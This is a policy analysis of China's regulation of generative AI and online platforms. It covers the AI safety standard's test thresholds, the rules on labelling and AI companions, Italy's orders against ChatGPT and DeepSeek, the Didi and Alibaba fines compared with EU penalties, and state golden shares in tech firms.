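The accuracy clause mattered most to developers. A language model predicts plausible text, so no developer can guarantee that all of it is true, and a literal reading of the draft would have made every chatbot illegal.

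DigiChina's translators read the draft as covering research and development, though the Chinese could also mean only products that reach the public. The law firm Han Kun, in *平衡与发展* (2023), said the final rules' explicit exclusion of AI not offered to the public greatly reduced the burden on developers and reassured companies that wanted to use AI internally. The exclusion also lets a bank use an unfiled model to help judge loan applications, because the bank isn't offering generated content to the public, even though the model may affect as many people as a chatbot.

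Other changes made less difference than they seem to. Rules on synthetic media still require companies to verify users' real names. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) presents dropping the fine as a gentler approach that puts guidance and correction first, but regulators can still impose heavier fines under the data and cybersecurity laws. The final text is also harsher in places. It adds harm to the "national image" to the list of forbidden content, and Article 20 lets the CAC arrange technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

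Drafters weakened the duties that engineers couldn't meet and kept the political ones, probably because the objectors were mostly developers and the ministries that support them.

The influence of other ministries is the easiest to see in the final Measures. The CAC wrote the draft alone, and it adopted the Measures at its own meeting on 23 May 2023, according to its Order No. 15. Six other bodies, including the ministries of science, education and industry and the state planner, then agreed to the text before its release in July. The final version cites the law on scientific and technological progress as a legal basis and adds articles encouraging innovation, chips and shared computing power. These additions match the mandates of the new signatories.

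Company influence is harder to trace. Tech Jacks Solutions says that Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and government research institutes pushed back against the draft, but such lobbying seldom leaves public records linking an objection to a clause. Han Kun says only that the regulators absorbed a wide range of public comments. Companies and scholars are named in the technical standard that followed. Its 41 drafting organisations include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant and DeepSeek, as well as Tsinghua University and the China University of Political Science and Law. More than half are companies, and several of these offer models that must meet the standard.

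### The safety standard in numbers

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It names 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a full English translation.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
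| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to mental health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine or finance | 20 |

The company builds its own test materials. It needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly, and at least 2,000 questions that test what the model generates, updated monthly. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Without the questions it should answer, a model could pass by refusing everything that sounds sensitive.

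Testing starts with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the company samples it and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection. Then it checks the filtered data, the model's answers and its refusals:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Errors allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
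| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data of each type | 98% acceptable | 2% |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
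| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

The standard is a GB/T document, so it is formally a recommendation, and the appendices with most of these numbers are labeled "for reference". But the main text requires the 90% rate, and Pi and colleagues describe the standard as the de facto benchmark for filing. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, because competition in Chinese AI is fierce and releases are fast.

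Some of the safety standard's requirements are easy to check. For example, it suggests that users should need at most four clicks from the main screen to reach the option that stops a company from training on their messages. The Recommendation Provisions, by contrast, require an off switch for personalised feeds but don't specify how easy it must be to reach.

### A model that only just passes

A company could write the smallest allowed bank of 2,000 questions and draw 1,000 at random. The seven risks to people's rights need only 20 questions each, or 140 in the bank, so about 70 would appear in the sample. A model could give unacceptable answers to all of them, including by leaking private details and defaming people, and still score about 93% if it made no other mistakes. It would pass with about 30 errors to spare because the standard sets no minimum score for each risk.

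The same model would fail if it did this on political content. The bank must contain at least 400 questions on the eight core-values risks, so about 200 appear in the sample, and failing them all would lower the score to 80%. The refusal test, which has a pass mark of 95%, also covers core-values content and discrimination, but not privacy, copyright or defamation.

A model that only just meets the 90% mark will give bad answers far less than 10% of the time in ordinary use, because the test questions are meant to provoke them. The mark also applies to the model's raw output, so the company's filters may catch some of the remaining bad answers before a user sees them.

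A high score may partly reflect training on the test questions. The standard directs companies to improve the model with a bank of risk questions and then test it again, but nothing requires the final test to use questions left out of training. The officials' own questions, put to the model through the unfiltered accounts, are a better check, but the CAC publishes neither the questions nor the results.

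The first group mixes political tests with other safety tests. Subversion, separatism and harm to the national image are political offences specific to China's system, while terrorism, violent content and incitement to ethnic hatred are also covered by rules in many other countries. A CSET note on an earlier version of the document similarly distinguished internationally recognised risks, such as bias and copyright infringement, from rules on how to answer questions about China's politics and history. A service cannot pass by staying silent on these subjects, because the questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The model therefore has to give answers that officials can accept.

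The standard's 31 risks do not explicitly include help with weapons or hacking, although the entries on national security and on other illegal content could cover both. The standard mainly addresses public speech and tests little of what a very capable model might do.

### Synthetic media, labels and companions

The rules on synthetic media, which took effect in January 2023, cover software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. According to Legal 500, they divide responsibility between the company that offers the service, the firm that supplies the technology and the users. A company whose face-swapping app runs on another firm's model can't pass all its duties to that firm.

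Since 1 September 2025, companies must also label AI-generated content with a visible mark for users and hidden information in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the content must check for the hidden mark and tell viewers what they find. If the mark is missing but the uploader declares that AI made the item, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only traces of AI, it labels the item as suspected AI-generated content. A user can ask for a version without the visible mark, provided the user accepts responsibility and the company keeps a log for at least six months.

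An inspector can easily check whether a company's own images carry both the visible label and the hidden information. Copies are harder to check, because a screenshot usually loses the hidden information and a user can crop out the label. The system then depends on how well the platform detects AI content. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can also leave out both marks from the start.

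The rules on AI companions, chatbots that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship, took effect on 15 July 2026. They regulate how the software behaves as well as what content is banned. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that Article 8 forbids services to pander excessively to users or induce emotional dependence. Companies must remind users after two hours of continuous use, let them leave without obstruction, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user clearly expresses suicidal intent. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. They must also complete a security assessment at launch, and again after major technical changes and when a service passes 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users.

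The reminder and the ban on virtual partners for minors are easy to test, but no one has set a threshold for "excessively pandering" or for "addiction" in the Recommendation Provisions.

These rules were also softened before they were finalized. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the final version with the draft of December 2025. The draft covered all human-like AI, but the final text covers only continuous emotional interaction, which leaves out tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft required a human to take over a conversation in an emergency, but the final text calls for "necessary intervention measures". Protections for children became stricter, with a ban on virtual partners for minors and a parental consent requirement for users under 14.

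Companies reacted more strongly than the penalties would suggest. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, and it applies only where someone is actually harmed. Yet Tencent's Yuanbao closed its companion feature on 30 June, Alibaba's Qwen closed its own on 15 July, and ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang. Millions of people lost access to their characters, and some had kept up these relationships for years. The companies acted before any reported penalty, although Roeingh treats the closures as enforcement. They probably judged that a side feature wasn't worth a dispute with the regulator that also approves their main chatbots. The deterrent effect is limited, however. Under its privacy policy, Maoxiang only "may" require age verification, so a child can still claim to be an adult. Among the 133 services that completed filing in September and October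 2026, the CAC lists one human-like companion.

European rules on AI companions are newer and narrower than China's. The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would require companies to avoid features likely to create emotional dependence in minors. It has no equivalent of China's protections for elderly users.

### Italy's orders after launch

Western governments do not require general approval for a chatbot before the public can use it. Italy has come closest to stopping one, using data protection law. On 31 March 2023, according to a PwC briefing from April 2023, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, announced a temporary halt to ChatGPT, which had been public for four months. The authority objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, did not properly inform the people concerned and did not check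 users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

The Garante's conditions, published in April, required OpenAI to explain its use of data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users their age. The service returned on 28 April, before OpenAI had met all the longer-term demands. In December 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million, a decision OpenAI challenged in court. France and Spain also opened investigations in 2023, but neither took ChatGPT offline.

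On 28 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's app had become a worldwide success, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked which personal data the app collected and where it stored them. The two Chinese companies behind the service answered that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But the order bound only the two companies, so Italians could still download DeepSeek's open-weight model and run it, or use it through another provider.

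The order against OpenAI changed the product because the company wanted to stay in Italy and so had reason to negotiate. DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any power over it, which left only a barrier at the app stores. The Garante can act in two days, faster than any Chinese filing, but it acts only after the public has begun using a service and can change the service only if the company cooperates. It also has to choose its targets. In April 2025 it fined Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, €5 million for an inadequate privacy notice and weak age checks, more than two years after it first ordered Replika to stop using Italians' data.

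### What prior approval gains and costs

Prior approval makes delay a problem for the company rather than for the regulator and the public. In Italy, the public was using ChatGPT while the data protection authority, the Garante, was still finding out what it did and had to build the case. In China, the company loses money every week until it persuades officials that the model is acceptable, so it has a strong reason to hand over documents. Officials also see the unfiltered model, which the Garante could not demand before ChatGPT launched.

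The benefit of approving a service before launch fades as companies constantly revise their models. The safety standard leaves it to companies to reassess a model after an important update. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to the filing of only one service out of more than 1,200. It is hard to believe that almost no other company made a change worth reporting, so the filings probably describe models that have since been replaced. Fully retesting each update would fix this, but it would require many more tests and slow every improvement, including safety fixes.

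Delay does the most harm when technology moves quickly, because a company that waits six months for its approval number may launch a model its own engineers have already improved on. Large companies can have several models under review at once, but a start-up with one product may run out of money while it waits. Bit Wise suggests that some companies will concentrate on business customers or launch abroad first, so the strictest control may fall on the services Chinese consumers most want.

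The process is also hard to predict. Lawyers gave Bit Wise conflicting accounts of who starts the large model filing and whether provincial offices run tests themselves, and said the procedure changed from month to month. Companies cannot prepare for officials' unpublished questions the way they can for the standard's published numbers. OpenAI, by contrast, knew the Garante's reasons and could challenge them in court. Publishing the test method, a deadline and a written reason for each refusal would remove much of this uncertainty without weakening the test.

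The harm to free expression is harder to remove by changing the procedure. Every filed chatbot has to satisfy the same officials about politics, so a user who dislikes one service's answers on Chinese history will find similar limits in the next. The Italian orders concerned data and age checks, not the views expressed in the model's answers. A government could copy the Chinese procedure but test for privacy leaks or dangerous medical advice instead of harm to the national image. Officials would still have the power to keep a chatbot off the market because of what it might say. US courts would probably treat such a licence as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which the First Amendment almost never permits.

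## Inspecting, testing and punishing

China's shopping, delivery and ride-hailing platforms never went through prior approval, so regulators had to inspect them while they were operating and punish companies that broke the rules. In the largest Chinese cases, the fine came near the end, and other parts of the case often cost the company more.

### The tools

In July 2022 an official of the CAC, the internet regulator, listed measures the agency could use, including summoning companies for talks, ordering corrections, issuing warnings, fining, suspending business, removing apps and punishing the people responsible. Regulators also run special campaigns and security reviews, which combine several of these measures.

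| Tool | What regulators do | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summons (*yuetan*) | Call in executives, list problems and demand corrections | Takes days and needs no formal finding | Leaves no decision to appeal and little to check later |
| App removal | Order app stores to stop offering an app | Stops growth while the service keeps running | Does little about how the app treats existing users |
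| Special campaign | Pursue one kind of violation across many firms for a few months | Reaches firms that no single case would | Pressure falls when the campaign ends |
| Security review | Send officials into the company to examine its data and systems | Gives the deepest access | Regulators can keep the findings secret |
| Fine | Issue a penalty, sometimes set as a share of revenue | Other firms can see the price of a violation | Changes no software unless an order comes with it |

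A summons works best when the company expects harsher action to follow. In May 2025 the competition regulator SAMR and other agencies summoned Meituan, JD.com and Alibaba's Ele.me over a price war in food delivery. SAMR summoned the same three companies again in July, so the first meeting had evidently not settled the matter.

### Didi

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, raised $4.4 billion in New York at the end of June 2021. The CAC had urged it to wait for a review of its data practices, according to The Business Standard's *China fines Didi Global $1.2 bln for violating data security laws*. On 2 July, two days after the listing, regulators opened a cybersecurity review and barred Didi from registering new users. App stores then removed 26 of its apps, according to Pandaily's *Didi Resumes New User Registration After Lengthy Review by Chinese Authorities*. Officials from seven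 agencies later moved in to inspect the company. Shine's *Changing gears as Didi gets nod to resume new user registration* lists them as the CAC, SAMR, the ministries of public security, state security, natural resources and transport, and the tax administration.

The ban hurt Didi without stranding passengers or cutting off drivers' income overnight, because people who already had the app could still book rides and drivers still received orders. Didi's market share fell from 90% before the ban to 70% between March and August 2022, according to Caixin's *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users* (2023). Its revenue in the last quarter of 2021 was down 13%, although Reuters' *China's Didi faces rocky path to growth after winning U.S. delisting nod* noted that the pandemic had also damaged the business. At one point Didi had lost more than 80% of its market value. It left the New York exchange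 in June 2022, less than a year after joining.

On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. Webster (2022), in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*, translated the announcement and an official's answers to questions. The CAC had found 16 violations involving 64.709 billion pieces of personal information:

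| What Didi collected, stored or analysed | Items |
|---|---|
| Passengers' trip intentions, analysed without clear notice | 53.976 billion |
| Clipboard contents and lists of installed apps | 8.323 billion |
| Passengers' home cities, analysed without clear notice | 1.538 billion |
| Business trips and travel away from home, analysed without clear notice | 304 million |
| Precise locations | 167 million |
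| Home and work addresses | 153 million |
| Passengers' faces | 107 million |
| Everything else, including 57.8 million drivers' ID numbers stored in plain text | 141 million |

Trip intentions make up 83% of the total, which counts records rather than people, so a passenger who opened the app a hundred times could account for a hundred of them. The 107 million face records and the unprotected ID numbers are probably better evidence of the harm. Still, an agency that can count records by type across a company's 41 apps has seen much of its data. The published findings don't cover how Didi set fares or assigned rides to drivers, although the Recommendation Provisions had been in force for almost five months.

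The CAC said that Didi's data handling had seriously affected national security and that the company had feigned compliance with regulators' demands, but it withheld the details of these findings, citing national security. It also did not mention the New York listing.

In DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022), Mingli Shi concluded that the CAC had based the fine on the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows penalties of up to 5% of annual revenue. That law took effect in November 2021, four months after the review began, and Shi objected that the CAC had applied it retroactively. The CAC answered that the violations had continued after that date. Jamie Horsley, a legal scholar at Yale, pointed out that the CAC never published a full decision, so other companies could not learn how it had calculated the fine.

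Vincent Brussee of MERICS, a German research institute on China, argued in *Didi fine marks new phase in Beijing’s rectification of tech sector* that the real motive appeared to be national security more than privacy. The timing supports him, since the illegal collection began in June 2015 by the CAC's account, but the review started six years later, two days after the listing. The privacy violations could still be real, and the listing could explain why regulators looked for them.

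Didi resumed registering users on 16 January 2023, and its main app returned to the stores that week. Its car-pooling app and the Uber app it runs in China were still missing, according to South China Morning Post's *Didi Chuxing’s main app returns to Apple, Android app stores in China*. Didi had kept its market lead throughout. The state had shown that it could halt the company's growth and look inside its databases. It is unclear whether Didi now collects less data, because the public has only the company's statement that it carried out "comprehensive rectification".

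### Alibaba and Meituan

SAMR's cases against Alibaba and Meituan concerned forced exclusivity, where a platform makes merchants choose between it and its rivals. Alibaba enforced exclusivity partly through its software. According to SAMR's decision, merchants who also sold elsewhere could lose places in promotions and drop in Alibaba's search results. On 10 April 2021 SAMR ordered Alibaba to stop and fined it 18.228 billion yuan. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that the investigation took only four months and that SAMR gave the company credit for cooperating. The fine was 4% of Alibaba's sales in China. The legal maximum is 10%, and the American chipmaker Qualcomm was fined 8% in an earlier case.

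On 8 October 2021, SAMR fined the delivery company Meituan 3.442 billion yuan and made it return 1.289 billion yuan in deposits. Meituan had collected the deposits from 1.6 million merchants, about 800 yuan each, to hold them to exclusive deals. It had also charged higher commissions to restaurants that resisted exclusivity and had been slower to approve them for its app, according to Marketing-Interactive. Its share of China's food delivery orders rose from 62.4% in 2018 to 68.5% in 2020. SAMR also told the company to improve its commissions and protect riders' rights, Caixin (2021) reported.

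Both companies had to send SAMR compliance reports for three years, which gave the regulator a reason to examine them again after press coverage had faded. In August 2024 SAMR announced that Alibaba had completed its three years with good results, but the public could not check that judgement against the reports.

Exclusivity is a fairly easy violation to monitor because merchants know whether a platform has punished them for joining a rival, and many would complain. An order to protect riders is much vaguer, and Meituan was still receiving official guidance on the subject in February 2026.

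SAMR has since resumed action against the platforms. In September 2025 the market regulator in Zhengzhou ordered Trip.com, China's largest online travel agency, to correct its use of a tool that could change hotels' prices on the platform. SAMR opened its own case against the company for suspected abuse of dominance in January 2026. The same month, the State Council's competition commission began a study of food delivery, which could lead to changes in the market without a finding against any single firm.

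### Fines on one scale

Each share below is the fine divided by a year's revenue. For Alibaba and Meituan, this is sales within China, the figure SAMR used. For the others, it is the worldwide revenue of the company or its parent, from company accounts. Dollar values of the EU fines follow Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026), and the two fines on Chinese marketplaces are converted at eight yuan to the euro.

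| Company and case | Fine | Annual revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, exclusivity, 2021 | 18.228 billion yuan | 455.712 billion yuan (2019) | 4.0% |
| Meituan, exclusivity, 2021 | 3.442 billion yuan | 114.7 billion yuan (2020) | 3.0% |
| Didi, data, 2022 | 8.026 billion yuan | 173.8 billion yuan (2021) | 4.6% |
| Google, Android, 2018, as reduced in 2022 | $4.71 billion | $110.9 billion (2017) | 4.2% |
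| Apple, Digital Markets Act, 2025 | $570 million | $391 billion (2024) | 0.15% |
| Meta, Digital Markets Act, 2025 | $228 million | $164.5 billion (2024) | 0.14% |
| Temu, Digital Services Act, May 2026 | €200 million (1.6 billion yuan) | 393.8 billion yuan (PDD, 2024) | 0.4% |
| AliExpress, Digital Services Act, July 2026 | €550 million (4.4 billion yuan) | 996.3 billion yuan (Alibaba, year to March 2025) | 0.4% |
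| Google, Digital Markets Act, July 2026 | $1.02 billion | $402.8 billion (2025) | 0.25% |

Ant's 2023 fine and the €120 million fine that the European Commission imposed on X in December 2025 are missing because the companies did not publish their annual revenue. The fine on X was the Commission's first under the Digital Services Act.

The Chinese fines were roughly ten times larger, as a share of revenue, than those under the EU's two new platform laws. But the Android fine was about as large as Alibaba's by that measure, so the gap is not simply between China and Europe. The Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest "gatekeeper" platforms treat rivals, allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and the Digital Services Act allows up to 6%. The Commission's fines under both laws have been a small fraction of these maximums. Commission sources told the newspaper Ara that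 Google's latest fine was 0.22% of its revenue, slightly below the figure in the table.

Didi's fine may have been the largest the law allowed. Morgan Lewis (2022), a law firm, put it at more than 4% of annual revenue, close to the 5% limit. But Didi reported about 160.5 billion yuan of revenue from its ride business in China for 2021, and 5% of that is almost exactly the fine. The CAC may therefore have based the maximum fine on domestic ride revenue, though it has never explained its calculation.

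Chinese cases also end much sooner. SAMR completed its Alibaba case in four months. The Commission opened its Google investigations in March 2024, sent its preliminary view a year later and fined the company in July 2026, after 28 months. Google's appeals kept the earlier Android case open until 2 July 2026, eight years after the fine. Google could inspect the evidence and argue before judges at two levels, and it won a small reduction in the fine. Didi accepted its fine on the day the CAC announced it.

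### Why the share of revenue misleads

Didi's fine was 4.6% of a year's revenue, but the ban on new users caused it to lose a fifth of the market to competitors. The ban was the heavier penalty, and a comparison of fines alone would leave it out. Meituan also refunded deposits, which raised the cost of its case from 3.0% to 4.1% of revenue, not counting any business it lost once restaurants were free to join rivals.

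The small size of Google's 2026 fine is also misleading. In *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), the European Commission orders the company to stop favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search results and to let app developers direct customers to cheaper offers outside its Play Store. A week earlier, in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the Commission had set binding measures that give rival AI services equal access to Android's features and rival search engines some of Google's search data. Those measures came without a fine but could cost Google more than €890 million if they let a competitor grow.

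Google had 60 days to comply with the July decisions. After that, the Commission can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Google's parent company takes in about $1.1 billion a day, so the maximum daily charge would be about $55 million. At that rate, the total would exceed the fine in 19 days. The Commission may never use this power. The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) reported that regulators had praised Google's progress and that further fines were unlikely. Google had begun testing changes to its search results, but the Commission was still assessing some of them when it announced the fine.

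A large fine can also leave a company's business largely unchanged. In 2019 Facebook paid the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over privacy violations, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and more than twice the share Alibaba paid. The settlement imposed new privacy controls and oversight, but two of the five commissioners voted against it, partly because it did not restrict the collection of data for advertising.

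The comparison is only useful alongside a record of what the company had to change, who checked, and when.

### What the EU has ordered platforms to change

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has focused on the yearly risk assessments that the largest services must write. Temu's assessment relied on general information about online shopping and did not examine Temu's own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) concludes from this and similar cases that platforms can no longer rely on opaque internal judgements.

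In October 2026 the Commission accepted a plan from Temu to correct the failings. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu will examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods and will use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its changes work. It has four months to produce an interim assessment. This comes closer than any other order described so far to requiring a before-and-after test of an algorithm, though Temu does the measuring itself.

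Yearly assessments also create a record that regulators can use against a company. On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. The CAC could find the same pattern by comparing successive versions of filings in China, but outsiders would not know.

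The Commission has moved more slowly on feeds. In November 2026 it told TikTok to change its "For You" feed, nine months after its preliminary finding on addictive design (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Companies can avoid a fine by accepting binding commitments, and a ban must meet a very high threshold and go through a court (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The EU therefore has no power like the one the CAC used to freeze Didi's sign-ups within two days of its listing. The regime reached generative AI in August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which brings risk assessments and outside audits.

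### Campaigns and their counts

The CAC and three other departments ran a special campaign on platform algorithms from November 2024 to February 2025. It targeted narrow, repetitive feeds, manipulated hot-search lists, price discrimination and pressure on delivery workers. Companies inspected themselves first, and local regulators then checked their work.

In May 2025 the CAC said that the campaign had achieved some results but that problems persisted, including poorly working functions and low-quality recommended content. It called algorithm governance a long-term effort, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025). A regulator has little reason to understate its own success, so this is fairly good evidence that three months of pressure had not been enough to fix them.

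The 2026 campaign on AI misuse produced much higher totals. By early September, authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to People's Daily's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The targets included AI-made false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. The CAC said the providers of chatbots such as Doubao and Qwen had tightened their review of training data and output, and app stores were rechecking apps already on sale.

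These counts measure what officials and platforms did, and the state of the internet afterwards is a separate question:

- **Prevalence.** If users posted 6 million unlawful AI items during the campaign, regulators removed nearly all of them. If users posted 100 million, about 94% stayed up. The CAC gave no total.
- **Severity.** A cloned voice used for fraud and a vulgar cartoon each count as one item.
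- **Return.** Someone who uploads the same video ten times can add ten removals, and a banned user can open another account.
- **Mistakes.** The total presumably includes some lawful posts, but nobody outside can say how many.
- **Causes.** Removing a post leaves the model that generated it and the feed that spread it unchanged.

The 2,400 sites and apps "dealt with" outnumber the 2,200 generative AI services that had completed filing or registration by the end of October. But many of the 2,400 may have been ordinary websites that hosted AI content, and "dealt with" could mean anything from a warning to closure.

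The CAC could measure the campaign's results by having the same reviewers judge random samples of posts taken before it, at its end and six months later. If the share of unlawful AI content fell and then rose again, the campaign would have cleaned up posts without changing how the platforms operate.

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 also raised the top fine from 1 million yuan or less to 10 million. The new maximum applies to the most serious security failures and to leaving banned content online when the consequences are especially serious. Executives can be fined up to 1 million yuan. A fine of 10 million yuan could ruin a small AI company, but Didi's fine was 800 times that, so a regulator that wants to hurt a large platform will still turn to the data protection or competition laws.

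### Testing what the systems do

Outsiders have tested chatbots' answers to political questions more thoroughly than anything else that China's rules cover. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese and in English. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between the two languages. A model restricted only by censored Chinese training text should answer more freely in English, so the result suggests that companies also restrict their models deliberately.

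The design can't separate the effect of the filing system from that of older censorship rules, which Chinese companies would have to obey anyway. A closer test would compare one company's filed chatbot in China with the same model running without the company's filters. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the questions. Promptfoo, an American company that tests AI systems, gave DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China and reported in early 2025 that it refused about 85% of them. Neither percentage estimates how often an ordinary user is refused. Refusal rates don't capture smooth but one-sided answers, which the safety standard arguably encourages.

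Labels on AI-generated content are simpler to test. Researchers make items with AI, upload them and count how many get a label. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, did this in 2025 with 516 posts on Western platforms, and about 30% were labelled. A Chinese version would need two stages, one for the AI company's labels and one for the platform's. Testers would first check a file fresh from the chatbot for the visible and hidden marks, then upload one intact copy and one screenshot. If the platform labelled only the intact copy, its detection would depend on the hidden mark alone. Such tests cover only content made with the tools the testers used.

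The best-known evidence on personalisation switches in China remains Xiong Jie's 2022 trial, in which one user found the alternative feed suspiciously thin. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) shows what a stronger study would look like. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded their YouTube recommendations. A control group had a button that sent YouTube nothing, so Mozilla could attribute differences between the groups to the real buttons. The most effective of these, "Don't recommend channel", prevented only 43% of unwanted recommendations. However, the volunteers were not typical users, and the method works poorly inside phone apps, where most people in China watch video.

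| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Same political questions to Chinese and foreign models | Whether models differ in refusals and accuracy | Whether filing caused the difference |
| Uploading known AI content | How often labels appear on that content | How much unlabelled AI content is in circulation |
| One user turning off personalisation | Whether the switch exists and is easy to find | What typical users get, or why |
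| Experiment with a control group | Whether the switch changes recommendations, and by how much | Whether people are better off |

### Which duties regulators visibly enforce

Enforcement is most visible against content and missing filings, where officials can act on individual posts or apps. Regulators' largest fines punished exclusivity, the misuse of data and breaches of financial rules. None of the three big platform fines, on Alibaba, Meituan and Didi, was based on the Recommendation Provisions, which took effect only after SAMR had decided the Alibaba and Meituan cases.

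The duties on addiction, riders' deadlines and price discrimination have led to campaigns, guidance and company pledges, but no penalty on a comparable scale. This is partly because the rules set no threshold for addictive feeds and no fine for harming riders. The Didi review showed that inspectors could work through billions of records inside a company when the state regarded the case as a matter of national security. The same team could have examined how Didi paid its drivers, but nothing in the published findings suggests that anyone asked it to.

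## Taking shares, board seats and control of the algorithm

A director hears about at least some of a company's decisions in advance, while inspectors usually arrive after the company has changed its software. The Chinese state has therefore bought small stakes, with board seats, in several internet companies it regulates. With TikTok, the United States instead forced the app's Chinese parent to give up most of its stake in the company that now runs the American service.

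### How a 1% stake works

A special management share, or golden share, is a small state-held stake, often 1%, that carries a board seat or veto rights. The practice began in Britain (The China Project, *China may be taking influential stakes in more U.S.-listed companies*, 2021). China's leaders endorsed it for media companies in 2013, and the CAC's 2017 rules on online news extended it to some internet services. Sayari (2026), which sells data on corporate ownership, thinks Xi Jinping's original aim was probably to let media companies grow with private and foreign money while the Party kept some influence over them.

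When the state holds only 1% of a company, its power comes from rights written into the deal, not from its votes. A Chinese limited company needs two thirds of the votes to pass its most important resolutions, so a shareholder needs more than a third to block one by voting. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023).

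At Weibo, the state needed a share only in the company that holds the main Chinese licences, which is far cheaper than the same share of the listed group. China restricts foreign ownership of internet content businesses, so the Weibo that trades in New York and Hong Kong does not own these licences. A Chinese company called Weimeng holds them, and Weibo controls Weimeng by contract. According to Weibo's Hong Kong prospectus, four employees own 99% of Weimeng, and WangTouTongDa, a company backed by the CAC's investment fund, owns the other 1%. This stake has not legally made Weimeng a state company. Weibo told investors in its 2025 annual report that Weimeng still does not qualify for an online video licence, partly because the state does not control it.

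The best-known stake is in ByteDance, which owns Douyin and created TikTok. In 2021 a company backed by the same fund bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, since renamed Douyin Information Service. Wu Shugang, a Party official who had overseen online comments at the CAC, joined the board. The technology site Mezha, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Wu has a say in strategy, investment, mergers, profit distribution and the content on ByteDance's Chinese platforms. TikTok has said that ByteDance accepted the stake to get a news licence in China and that it does not affect business abroad.

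Alibaba's subsidiaries have at least two such shareholders. An investment vehicle of the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group took 1% of a unit of Youku, Alibaba's video service, in September 2022, according to Asia Financial. In January 2023 an entity under the CAC's fund bought 1% of another subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao, to tighten control over content at Youku and the web browser UCWeb. The subsidiary's new director, Zhou Mo, has the same name as a mid-level CAC official, The Irish Times reported.

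Tencent was still negotiating at that point, and Mezha reports that it wanted a state agency from Shenzhen, its home city, to hold the stake instead of the Beijing fund. A city that depends on Tencent for jobs and taxes would probably be an easier shareholder to deal with than the internet regulator. Most of these stakes are in content companies, but Manbang is a truck-hailing platform. The China Project links the state's interest in it to its large store of transport and user data.

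### State money in AI model companies

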